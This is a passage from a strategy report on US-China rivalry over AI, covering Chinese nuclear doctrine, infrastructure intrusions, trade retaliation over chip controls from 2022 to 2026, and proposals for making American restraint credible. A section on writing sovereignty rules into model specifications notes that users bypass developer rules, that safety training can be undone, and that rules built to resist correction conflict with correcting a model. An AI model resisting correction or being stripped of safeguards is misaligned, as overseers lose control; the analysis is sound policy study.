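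China began building the silos before ChatGPT was released, so the build-up cannot have started as a response to a race for superintelligence, though it could still become part of one. For a government that feared an American AI breakthrough, building more warheads and hiding them better would be the least aggressive way to protect itself, because this would threaten retaliation without disrupting any laboratory. Washington is unlikely to see it that way. Chivvis, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.-China Relations for the 2030s*, observe that when governments expect a war, the steps they take to protect themselves often make it more likely.

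### Chinese views of nuclear escalation

Fiona Cunningham and Fravel examined Chinese writings and interviewed Chinese strategists for a 2019 article. They found that most doubted anyone could keep a nuclear war limited once it began. This made the strategists confident that no nuclear war would start, because both governments would understand the danger and hold back. Chinese doctrine at the time covered only retaliation and included no clear plan for limited nuclear use.

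American strategists worry more than Chinese strategists that a conventional war could turn nuclear by accident, for example if American strikes on Chinese missiles or command posts also hit nuclear forces. But the Americans are more confident that a small nuclear exchange could stay small. Cunningham and Fravel think this combination is dangerous because China might start or expand a conventional war without seeing how close it was to the nuclear threshold. The United States might then use a few nuclear weapons to try to end the war, and China might respond with all its remaining nuclear weapons.

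The confidence they describe would also weaken the strongest reason to expect China to show restraint over AI. In the second section's worked example, a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear exchange added 2 to China's expected losses, enough to remove its incentive to attack. If Chinese leaders put the chance at one in a hundred, it would add only 0.2. China could therefore have good reason to fear nuclear war without that fear affecting its decision about sabotage.

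The interviews predate the discovery of the silos and most of the purges. Chinese officers may have become less confident as their missiles became quicker to launch. They are also specialists, and nobody knows whether Xi shares their view.

A crisis can also begin without anyone deciding to start one. *China's Military Decision-Making* (2023) lists an accident between ships or aircraft as one of three ways a dangerous confrontation could start. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and the Chinese pilot died. China held the American crew for 11 days and released them after the United States sent a carefully worded letter of regret. Both governments wanted to end that crisis, but relations are much worse now.

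### Access to American infrastructure

In February 2024 American security agencies and several allies reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had gained access to the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water companies, and in some cases had kept it for at least five years. Because the agencies saw little worth spying on in many of these networks, they concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a major crisis or war. China denies involvement.

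If the agencies are right, this is good evidence of preparation, but not that China has decided to attack. Armed forces prepare for many wars they hope to avoid, and this kind of access gives leaders an option without committing them to use it. Taiwan is the most likely reason for the preparation. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting had made indirect remarks that American participants took as an admission and as a warning about support for the island.

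The oldest of these intrusions began well before Chinese leaders had much reason to fear American AI, so they are weak evidence of how China would respond to it. But they do make sabotage more practical, because AI data centres need large supplies of electricity. They also add to the danger of misunderstanding. If the United States discovered an intrusion at a power company during a dispute over AI, it would have no quick way to tell whether the intrusion was an old precaution for a conflict over Taiwan or part of a new plan to attack an AI laboratory.

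### From territory to AI

In nearly all of Fravel's cases, Chinese leaders could point to something visible, such as a new border post or a treaty under negotiation. An AI lead is much harder to observe. Data centres are easy to see, but outsiders struggle to judge what the models inside them can do, and China's own experts disagree about whether those capabilities matter. The Chatham House survey and Di Dongsheng's essay show that many of these experts are confident. If leaders do not think their window for action is closing, they will not go to war for that reason.

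Foreign analysts disagree about this too. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Closing Window* (2025) argues that Beijing's limits are frustrating its ambitions and that the pressure could lead it to gamble recklessly. It recommends deterring China while leaving it ways to back down. China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet* acknowledges many of the same problems, including the chip controls, but argues that American policy should not assume China is declining and therefore aggressive.

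If the American lead in AI grows gradually, there could be a long period of calm, like the 18 years in which other countries took one reef after another in the Spratlys before China acted. But China was gaining the means to act during those years. If it fell steadily behind in AI, and AI improved cyber defences and weapons, its ability to counter the American lead would shrink while it waited. A Chinese leader who believed this would feel more urgency than the country's admirals did in the 1970s.

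In a dispute over AI, China also has no equivalent of Jinmen, a target close to the dispute that it can attack in a measured way. China could shell the island on alternate days, and everyone understood what the shelling meant. An attack on an American data centre would be an attack on the United States itself, and covert sabotage might send no message. Chinese leaders who wanted to show resolve over AI would therefore be tempted to act where they already have the means and a familiar set of signals, mostly around Taiwan or in trade.

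Taiwan is also where Fravel's findings apply most directly. If American AI seemed likely to make the island impossible to take or blockade, for instance through large numbers of autonomous drones, Beijing would see its bargaining power fall in its most important territorial dispute. The closest precedent is from 1957, when China learned that the United States planned to base nuclear-capable Matador missiles on Taiwan, and shelled Jinmen the following year. A deployment like that would be a stronger reason to expect China to use force than a new AI model that scored higher on tests, even if the model did more to change the balance of power.

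## How Beijing answered US technology controls and AI diplomacy, 2022 to 2026

Chinese leaders could most easily show resolve over AI through trade. Since 2022, the United States has repeatedly restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Beijing has sometimes retaliated, sometimes complained and waited, and sometimes made a deal. The American plans would also rely mainly on export controls to preserve the US lead in AI, so this dispute is the most direct recent test of whether China escalates or accommodates.

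### Metals in answer to chips

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of many machines for making them. China had few ways to retaliate immediately. It complained to the World Trade Organization that December, and in May 2023 it banned products of the American memory-chip maker Micron from critical infrastructure. Mostly it spent money, including 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for a new state chip fund in 2024. As with the space station, the policy predated the US restrictions, since Beijing had set up the first of these funds in 2014. The controls probably changed Chinese companies more than the government, because most companies had preferred the better foreign chips and could no longer count on getting them.

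In July 2023, China announced that from 1 August it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military sensors. Days earlier, the Netherlands had announced limits on chipmaking machines that Washington had pressed for. The United States tightened its chip controls that October and again in December 2024. China then banned exports of both metals to the United States, along with antimony, which is used in ammunition and electronics. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The ban gained China nothing at the time, as American buyers drew on stocks or bought through third countries and the chip controls stayed in place.

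China's controls on rare earth exports worked better. Several of these 17 metals are essential to the strong magnets in cars, wind turbines and missiles. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China required licences to export seven of them. Within weeks carmakers were short of magnets, and Ford stopped work at a plant in Chicago. The two governments cut their tariffs in May, quarrelled over how fast China was issuing licences, and settled again in June. Soon afterwards, partly because of Chinese pressure, the United States dropped a ban on selling chip-design software to China that it had introduced only that spring.

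On 29 September 2025 Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China announced far broader rare-earth controls. Foreign manufacturers would have needed a Chinese licence to export goods containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, and Beijing would have reviewed uses in advanced chips or in AI with military potential case by case. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. On 30 October he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, and each side agreed to suspend its newest measure for a year. In November China also suspended its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony. It kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April, so it could slow the supply of magnets again without announcing anything new.

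### Chips on offer, and two summits

In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best. The Commerce Department changed its licensing rules to match in January 2026, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. By the end of May it had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to a congressional committee cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). The committee also said that Alibaba and ByteDance had sent comments on the proposed sales conditions through Nvidia.

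Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was building its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because an approval only permits shipment. They also suggest that Chinese companies want the chips enough to negotiate over the terms, while the government, which has turned down weaker Nvidia chips before, still does not seem desperate for American computing power.

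After Trump's summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments set up a Board of Trade to manage tariff cuts. In June the United States moved to close what it called loopholes in its chip rules, and China's commerce ministry urged it to "correct its erroneous practices" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). The ministry did not threaten countermeasures.

Xi visited Washington in September. On the eve of the talks, Bessent announced that the two sides would extend the Busan truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027 while they explored "a bigger deal". China was buying the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm goods, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), a report from ChinaTechNews.com. The leaders agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods from each side. China's commerce ministry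 welcomed the extension as a stable setting for cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the ministry had threatened "resolute countermeasures" in the dispute over distillation.

### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies cannot import Nvidia's best chips, but they had been renting them in data centres elsewhere, especially in Southeast Asia, and training models there over the internet. On 16 November the Commerce Department published a rule against this. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) sets out its main requirements:

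- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know, or have reason to know, that it gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".
- Most exports of such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence, because Washington thinks chips are especially likely to leak to China from there.
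- Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or stricter licensing.

An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, rates at about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit of 12 million units. Training a leading model takes many thousands. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad notes in its guide, *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), that the text leaves open whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. If it applies to them together, the rule could affect even small firms. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to keep serving Chinese clients, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

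The rule's timing was partly due to the resignation on 11 November of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a prominent opponent of strict chip controls. He resigned over an affair with a Chinese businesswoman whom American intelligence suspected of spying. Beijing denies that she was a spy. Unusually, the Commerce Department's announcement, quoted in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent had negotiated the AI incident channel with Beijing two months earlier. Chinese officials could therefore see the rule as the result of a quarrel inside the administration, which might pass, or as proof that the Americans who talk to them about safety also want to hold China back.

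Two Chinese ministries responded on 17 November. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington was applying its laws to other countries' business, and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry went further, saying that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It also asked for a return to consultation. It named no specific measure or date, so this was again close to bluster in Weiss and Dafoe's sense.

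### Shenzhen and the weeks after

Trump landed in Shenzhen the next day for a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders, and Xi met him at the airport with a hug. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Xi had not gone to the airport for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. They talked on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, then had an unplanned lunch that kept Vladimir Putin waiting. Xi said the two countries should manage disagreements "to prevent conflicts from escalating". China's account of the meeting did not mention chips.

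According to Global Times (2026), which relied on Xinhua, Trump told Xi that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Similar American statements helped calm the crises of 1999 and 2002, and Beijing may have valued this one more than any concession on data centres.

The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to return on 28 November. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, and its commerce ministry had just threatened countermeasures, so Beijing could have let the ban return. Instead, on 24 November, the ministry extended the suspension until 27 January. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) notes that this came hours after Huang returned to his job with Trump's help, though nothing shows that one caused the other. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called the extension a sign of "continued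 goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that China had not dismantled any part of its control system. Exporters still need licences, and sales to the American military remain illegal.

Washington did not return the gesture. On 25 November it announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners over excess manufacturing capacity, including a 20% rate for China. On 30 November it warned American companies that China was becoming a riskier place to do business, citing six Chinese decrees issued since April. Beijing replied that the decrees are defensive and aimed at no particular country, according to Global Times' *China rejects US business risk warning, citing double standards*.

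The same day, China announced that exporters of advanced legged robots would need licences from 29 December. The official reason was that such robots can do military reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the measure as a tit-for-tat response to limits Washington put on foreign robots in July. Chinese companies shipped 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026. But The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) reports that Unitree, one of the largest makers, earns more than 40% of its revenue abroad, and its shares fell by about 8%. Withholding robots hurts Chinese industry more directly than withholding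 gallium does, and the United States had already begun to keep them out.

Beijing does not appear to have announced anything by early December that it described as a response to the remote-access rule. On 1 December the commerce ministry was still complaining about the rule, which it listed among US measures taken since Busan, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026).

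This restraint may be temporary. Xi and Trump expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The truce runs out on 10 January, the minerals suspension on 27 January, and the grace period for existing data centres on 17 February. Chinese companies can keep using many of their rented chips until the grace period ends, so Beijing can bargain in Miami, see whether the truce survives, and still retaliate before the rule takes full effect. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers have already suspended some shipments to China. If more suppliers do the same, waiting will do China more harm.

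### What the two governments agreed on AI

The Chinese and US governments continued AI diplomacy throughout, including official talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement included no way to verify compliance, and neither country had proposed letting a machine make that decision.

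At the Washington summit of September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet next by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Two months later, however, The Straits Times described the two sides as having agreed "in principle to explore" a system for reporting incidents, which is short of a working channel.

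The two sides also want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Beijing has said since 2023 that it wants global governance through the United Nations.

The accounts of Shenzhen differ more. Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on a human role in military decisions that use AI. In the Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI "always" under human control, with no reference to armed forces. That phrase is broad enough to include Bessent's version, but Xi had already used much the same phrase at home in July. Bessent's wording also varied. He said that people should be involved in "any military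 decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Only the first would clearly cover a drone choosing a target. Without an agreed text, neither government can hold the other to a promise.

In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Beijing could have broken off the dialogue over remarks like that, or over the chip rule, but it treated them as a separate matter and kept talking. But these understandings don't limit what China may build or require inspections of its laboratories. China concedes very little by accepting them, and they are much easier to accept than Amodei's proposals.

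### Leverage, Trump or time

| US move | Chinese reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: chip controls | Trade complaint, subsidies for Chinese chips | Controls stayed and grew |
| 2023: tighter American and allied controls | Licences for gallium and germanium | No visible concession |
| December 2024: wider chip controls | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Controls stayed |
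| April 2025: tariffs | Licences for seven rare earths | Tariff cuts; US lifted its software ban |
| September 2025: longer blacklist | Much wider rare-earth controls | Both suspended after Busan |
| December 2025 and January 2026: H200 sales allowed | Few orders, according to Bessent | Truce continued |
| June 2026: chip "loopholes" closed | Protest | No visible change |
| July 2026: limits on foreign robots | Licences for robot exports, announced in November | Too early to say |
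| November 2026: remote-access rule | Threat, then a warm summit and a longer minerals suspension | Rule in force |

Beijing is usually said to retaliate where it has leverage and then bargain, which fits 2025 very well but other years less well. China's retaliation in 2023 and 2024 led to no bargain until rare earth restrictions and tariffs had made the dispute more damaging to both countries. Rare earths were different because factories ran short within weeks. Even then, Washington gave up recent measures but kept the controls of 2022. It loosened those controls in December 2025, but Nvidia had also lobbied for that, so China's leverage may not have been the reason.

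The same explanation can account for the quiet of November 2026 if Beijing was saving its leverage. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that bringing back the rare-earth controls would end the truce. Zhang's theory, that China coerces less when the economic cost is high, predicts the same restraint. But almost any Chinese response would fit the leverage explanation, since retaliation would count as using leverage and inaction as saving it.

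Garcia Herrero's other explanation is Trump, whom she calls "Xi's best option". He restored Nvidia's chip sales, plays down spying, and wants to keep selling China less advanced chips. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, expects Democrats in the new Congress to demand stricter controls from January, so Xi has reason to get what he can from Trump first. But Trump was also president in October 2025, when Beijing retaliated with its toughest controls three weeks before an expected meeting with him. The main difference by 2026 was that China had a truce it could lose by retaliating.

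Some Chinese scholars are also wary of relying on Trump. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year, but warned in the same interview against "excessive illusions" because the meeting would not change America's choice to compete. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said summits become valuable when officials can settle disputes without involving the two presidents every time. The remote-access rule, issued three days before a summit, suggests officials are still far from being able to do so.

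China may also be trying to gain time. Each extension of a truce gives Chinese chipmakers a few more months and lets Chinese laboratories keep renting or importing what they can. This would explain why Beijing welcomes truces as short as two months but orders few H200s. Delay also helps the United States. Pax Silica exists partly to find sources of minerals outside China, and by Anthropic's figures, Huawei would fall further behind Nvidia in total computing power between 2026 and 2027. Delay makes sense for China only if its leaders expect the contest to last long enough for Chinese chips to catch up, which is what Di and others close to officials have written.

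Another possibility is that Beijing did not expect the rule to hurt much because Chinese companies would find ways round it, and so had less reason to risk a trade war over it. American enforcement has been patchy. Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips to China, according to *Pemerintah Tiongkok Respons Kesaksian Jensen Huang, Tolak Isu Teknologi Jadi Keamanan*, an Indonesian news report. A Chinese university with close ties to the army reportedly bought H200s in October even though it was on the American blacklist.

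Not every Chinese control is a response to Washington. On 18 November, the day Trump arrived, China began requiring licences to export tunnel-boring machines to "sensitive countries" with which it has territorial disputes. The Straits Times' *Boring war* reports that scholars think the target is India's construction near the Himalayan border. The rule also bars importers elsewhere from passing the machines on to such countries without Beijing's permission, much like the "long-arm jurisdiction" that the foreign ministry had condemned the day before. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University says China is "systematically identifying" technologies in which its companies matter and placing controls on them. If he is right, the robot licences are part of a longer effort to build leverage, and Beijing might have introduced them whatever Washington did in July.

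The truce probably explains most of China's restraint in November, though Trump's attitude and the wish for time gave Beijing further reasons to keep the truce. The next few months should help show which reason matters most. If it is leverage, China is likely to retaliate once the truce ends or the rule starts to have an effect, whoever is making American policy. If it is Trump, Beijing will probably take a harder line as Congress takes control of export policy away from him. If China is buying time, it will probably keep accepting short extensions, even on worsening terms, until its own chips are good enough.

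### Why survival would be different

The Busan truce works because each side remains able to punish the other. Both have suspended measures that they can bring back with a notice from a ministry, so neither has to trust the other very far. The theory of preventive action concerns a situation in which one side loses that ability.

An example with invented numbers and the same discount factor of 0.9 illustrates the difference. Suppose that if Washington breaks the truce, China withholds minerals, and the United States loses 1 a year from the next year on. If China can keep this up for ever, the present value of the loss is 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, and Washington keeps the truce unless it would gain more than that by breaking it. Now suppose powerful AI would let the United States do without Chinese minerals after two years, by designing substitutes or speeding up new mines. The loss is then only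 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Washington would break the truce for a gain of 2, and China could foresee this.

China's leverage would therefore be weakest when it had most to fear. Pax Silica could also erode that leverage, though more slowly, even without a breakthrough in AI. A Chinese leader who expected this would have a reason to use China's hold on minerals while it was still strong. So far Beijing has instead renewed the suspension, so its leaders either expect that hold to last or think the truce is worth more than using it now.

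The stakes were also limited. Tariffs and magnet shortages cost both countries money, and a president could recover from giving way on soybeans. Nobody in Beijing seems to have thought that losing a round of the dispute would bring down the Party. Leaders who expected that would accept far greater risks, as in the earlier worked example, so the Chinese leadership's calm behaviour over gallium is weak evidence of how it would act if it feared for the Party's survival.

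The remote-access rule comes closest to testing whether Xi thinks the next year of AI training will decide his government's survival, because it concerns the computing power that Chinese laboratories need to keep up. After the rule, a Chinese ministry issued a threat, but Xi still hugged Trump at the airport. If Xi thought the stakes were that high, he would probably have put more pressure on Trump in Shenzhen, or at least had his officials mention chips in their account of the meeting.

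## Whether the United States could convince Beijing of its restraint

Chinese leaders do not yet seem to see an American lead in AI as a threat to their survival. If that changed, Washington would want them to believe that it would leave them alone even once it had the power to do otherwise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), by researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines how Washington might persuade them.

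*Restraint* here means a strategy in which the United States shows that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another state's survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling" that state. A restrained United States could still compete with China for markets, allies and technology, so the promise is much narrower than an end to what Beijing calls containment. Patell and Guest write about the survival and sovereignty of countries, but the people deciding on war in Beijing would also want assurances about the survival of the Communist Party. A promise that left the Party out would probably not reassure them.

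### Two reasons to doubt a promise

Convincing Beijing of American restraint is a commitment problem. Patell and Guest divide it into two parts, the first of which they call *power shift*. A penalty that would restrain the United States today may matter little to a far more powerful United States later. A fine equal to 10% of current annual American output would be only 1% of output if AI made the economy ten times larger. American behaviour today is also weak evidence of what Washington would do when no other country could stop it.

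The second part is *type shift*. Theorists usually give each state a fixed "type", which here means how much it would want to dominate its rivals. But governments and the people in them can change. Trump's term ends in January 2029, soon after the date of Anthropic's favourable scenario, so someone else might inherit any advantage he gained. Beijing might also expect any president to become more aggressive as domination came within reach.

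Patell and Guest give a formula for when China would do better to wait than to start a war. Suppose China loses *c* if it starts a war now and a larger amount, *V*, if the United States tramples it later. If *p* is the chance that a restrained United States turns aggressive, China does better to wait only while *p* is at most *c*/*V*. If being trampled would be four times as bad as war, China would fight once *p* passed 25%. If war would be nearly as bad as being trampled, because it might turn nuclear, China would wait even if it thought the United States very likely to turn aggressive.

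### Five ways to make a promise credible

Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal and one stronger kind of commitment. To compare them using invented numbers, suppose that a preventive war would lower the United States' payoff by 3, and that trampling China would add 10 to the payoff of an aggressive American government and nothing to that of a restrained one.

*Tying hands* means accepting a penalty that applies only if the promise is broken. A president could publicly vow that American AI would never be used to undermine another country's sovereignty, so that breaking the vow would damage his reputation. In the example, a penalty of 10 would leave even an aggressive government with nothing to gain by attacking, so China would not need to know which kind of government it faced.

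Damage to the United States' reputation is unlikely to be that large a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to Beijing, especially if they thought the country had gained by it. Foreign governments punish broken promises mainly by refusing to cooperate later, and a dominant United States might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since Americans might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a resentful one, but that it would be too small.

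Their appendix treats a type shift, in which an aggressive government replaces a restrained one, as something that could break this arrangement. That change alone would not break it, because a penalty of 10 deters both kinds of government. The arrangement would fail if later leaders valued domination at more than 10, or if the penalty had shrunk by then.

*Sunk costs* are paid up front and never recovered. Washington could, for example, pay for an expensive programme using AI to treat disease in China. A restrained government would pay up to 3 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 13, because it would also gain a chance to dominate. An aggressive government would therefore pay any amount that a restrained one would, so China learns nothing from the payment.

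*Instalment costs* are costs that a state commits to paying in the future, whatever it does later. An example would be an American commitment to fund an AI inspection centre every year. Such a commitment has the same defect, because an aggressive government would also be willing to pay until it was ready to attack.

*Reducible costs* are incurred at the start but recovered through good behaviour. For example, the United States could place a large stock of AI chips in another country's hands and lose them if it attacked. The penalty would be material, so it wouldn't depend on voters or foreign opinion. A deposit of 10 would work in the example, but governments have little experience with such deposits and would struggle to agree on one large enough.

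The strongest commitments are *foreclosure guarantees*, which remove the option of attack altogether. For example, American AI could be unable to design a disarming weapon, or could reliably refuse to do so whoever asked. Such a guarantee would completely reassure China if China could confirm it, but confirming it would be extremely hard.

### Writing sovereignty into AI models

AI companies publish *model specifications*, which set out how a model should behave. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other states' sovereignty to these documents, a principle the United States has already accepted in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China.

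The modest version of the proposal is a signal of US restraint. The government could require audits whenever anyone removed the rule from a model, let very few people use the altered version, and change the rule only through a public process. An official who wanted AI help with an attack would then face delay and possible exposure, though probably not enough to stop a determined president.

The ambitious form is a foreclosure guarantee covering every American system. Delaney describes one in which a model must refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and must also block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. He expects Washington to be reluctant. The difficulties are considerable:

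- Companies cannot yet make models obey such rules reliably, and users often get models to do things their developers forbade.
- China would have to check the models it knew about and also satisfy itself that there were no others in secret data centres. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo much of its safety training, so inspectors would have to return.
- A model that refused to plan an attack could still help to invent better sensors, materials or drones, which people could then use in one. Forbidding all such research would also block a great deal of useful science.
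- The rule would have to survive as each model helped to build the next. Safety researchers generally want to be able to correct a model's goals, and a rule designed to resist correction works against that. The same methods could fix a bad principle in place for good.

Even if the engineering worked, the meaning of "sovereignty" would be disputed. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so by its definition an American model that respected sovereignty would refuse to help defend the island. If the rule allowed such help, Beijing would see a loophole where war is most likely. Beijing would also say that AI tools for dissidents broke the rule. A narrower rule against helping to disarm another country's nuclear forces or remove its government by force would be easier to define, and closer to what Patell and Guest mean by trampling.

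Limits built into chips might prevent some dangerous uses more securely than training does. Their designers think the technology could take several years, and it would not solve the problem of inventions with both civilian and military uses.

The companies write these documents, but the government would decide whether to go to war. Because Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo as a sign of American state power, Beijing might give Washington some credit for a rule that Anthropic or OpenAI adopted. But it would want to know whether the Pentagon used the same version.

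### Laws, offices and war powers

Washington could also change who makes decisions about AI weapons and who is told about those decisions. It could appoint military and political leaders with a record of respecting sovereignty, but foreign governments may not notice that record, and the appointees could change their minds or leave.

New weapons designed with AI would probably fall under Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's rules for its most secret projects. For some of these projects, the defence secretary can limit reports to a handful of people in Congress. Patell and Guest suggest ending that exception for weapons derived from AI, and declaring that the United States would use such weapons only in response to aggression. They acknowledge that if Washington announced special rules for AI weapons, Beijing might conclude that the United States was close to having some.

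Their proposals on war powers are more substantial. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents often use force without asking it. A 1973 law requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless it approves. Government lawyers have avoided even these limits by arguing that the 2011 air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities" and that the 2018 strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. The Trump administration said it did not need approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

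A law that made the president consult Congress before striking first would give members a chance to object, but only if its wording covered the attack. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted or was expected to last more than a week. An attack by autonomous systems might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Congress did not pass that bill or two later ones with similar aims.

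Covert action leaves another gap. The president normally has to tell the congressional intelligence committees before it begins, but in some cases can tell only eight senior members of Congress, or inform the committees afterwards "in a timely fashion". Congress could replace that phrase with a deadline and drop some of the exceptions. The president could also adopt a no-first-strike policy more quickly by memorandum, but a successor could cancel it just as quickly.

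Beijing has little reason to think Congress is friendlier to China than Trump is. Even so, requiring the president to consult Congress before an attack might reassure Beijing somewhat, because a disarming strike depends on surprise, and a plan known to dozens of legislators is more likely to leak. But the attack on Iran makes this signal much less convincing, because Chinese officials who watched it would question whether a new consultation rule would have changed anything.

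### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also describe three schemes that they consider speculative and that Washington would be very unlikely to accept today.

An *escrow* is a deposit held by a third party. If the third party returned the deposit on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then and attack, though the delay might give China time to catch up or negotiate. Chips are a better deposit because they could stay abroad indefinitely while Americans kept using them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. To keep the deposit valuable enough to matter in a much richer world, Washington could add to it over time or pledge things that AI cannot make plentiful, such as historical treasures.

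A dominant United States might take its deposit back by force, but it would then have to attack the host country and China at the same time. Finding a host looks like the harder problem. The country would have to be able to resist American pressure, and Washington would still have to trust it with America's best chips. The November rule on remote access shows how little Washington trusts foreign data centres.

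*Active shields*, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1987, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. To reassure Beijing, they would have to make up most of the American arsenal, and Beijing would have to be sure that nobody could remove the restriction. Each side would also have reason to learn how to fool the sensors that detect an attack. The United States might fake a Chinese attack to unlock its weapons, and China might hide a real one to keep them locked. In negotiations over what should allow the weapons to fire, each side would favour conditions it secretly knew how to fake.

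A simpler restriction would be to disable a missile when it enters Chinese airspace, since this would only require tracking the missile's location. But the United States couldn't use such a missile to retaliate against China, so the Pentagon could accept this restriction for only part of its arsenal.

Beijing might see even a perfect, purely defensive shield as a threat. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* describes Chinese scholars' concern about how missile defences affect nuclear stability. If the United States struck first with other weapons, China's retaliation would be the kind of attack that permits the shield's use. The shield could then stop the few surviving Chinese missiles and make the first strike succeed.

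The third scheme, *automatic degradation*, would damage American assets if evidence showed that the United States had struck first, for instance by cutting the power to military data centres. Patell and Guest compare it to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions returned after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. When European governments used the snapback in 2025, China and Russia refused to recognise the result, so even a penalty designed to be automatic needed cooperation. Automatic degradation would also give an enemy a reason to forge the evidence, since this could disable American forces just before an attack.

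### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

None of these measures would be enough if Beijing were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. Patell and Guest think the likely case is much less demanding, because Chinese leaders may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would use it against them.

In the earlier example, China fought if it put the overall chance of a hostile breakthrough above about 26%, with its loss from war set at 1 and Washington making the largest concessions it could. Suppose a Chinese leader puts each of the three chances at 70%. Multiplied together, they give an overall chance of 34%, so he would fight. Washington could prevent this by lowering his estimate of the third, American hostility, from 70% to just under 53%. If he were certain of the first two, Washington would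 have to lower it to 26%. If he put the first two at 50% each, the overall chance could not exceed 25%, so he would not fight however hostile he expected Washington to be.

He might also expect China to catch up after a few years. Reassurance would then have to last only until it did, so type shift would be less of a worry.

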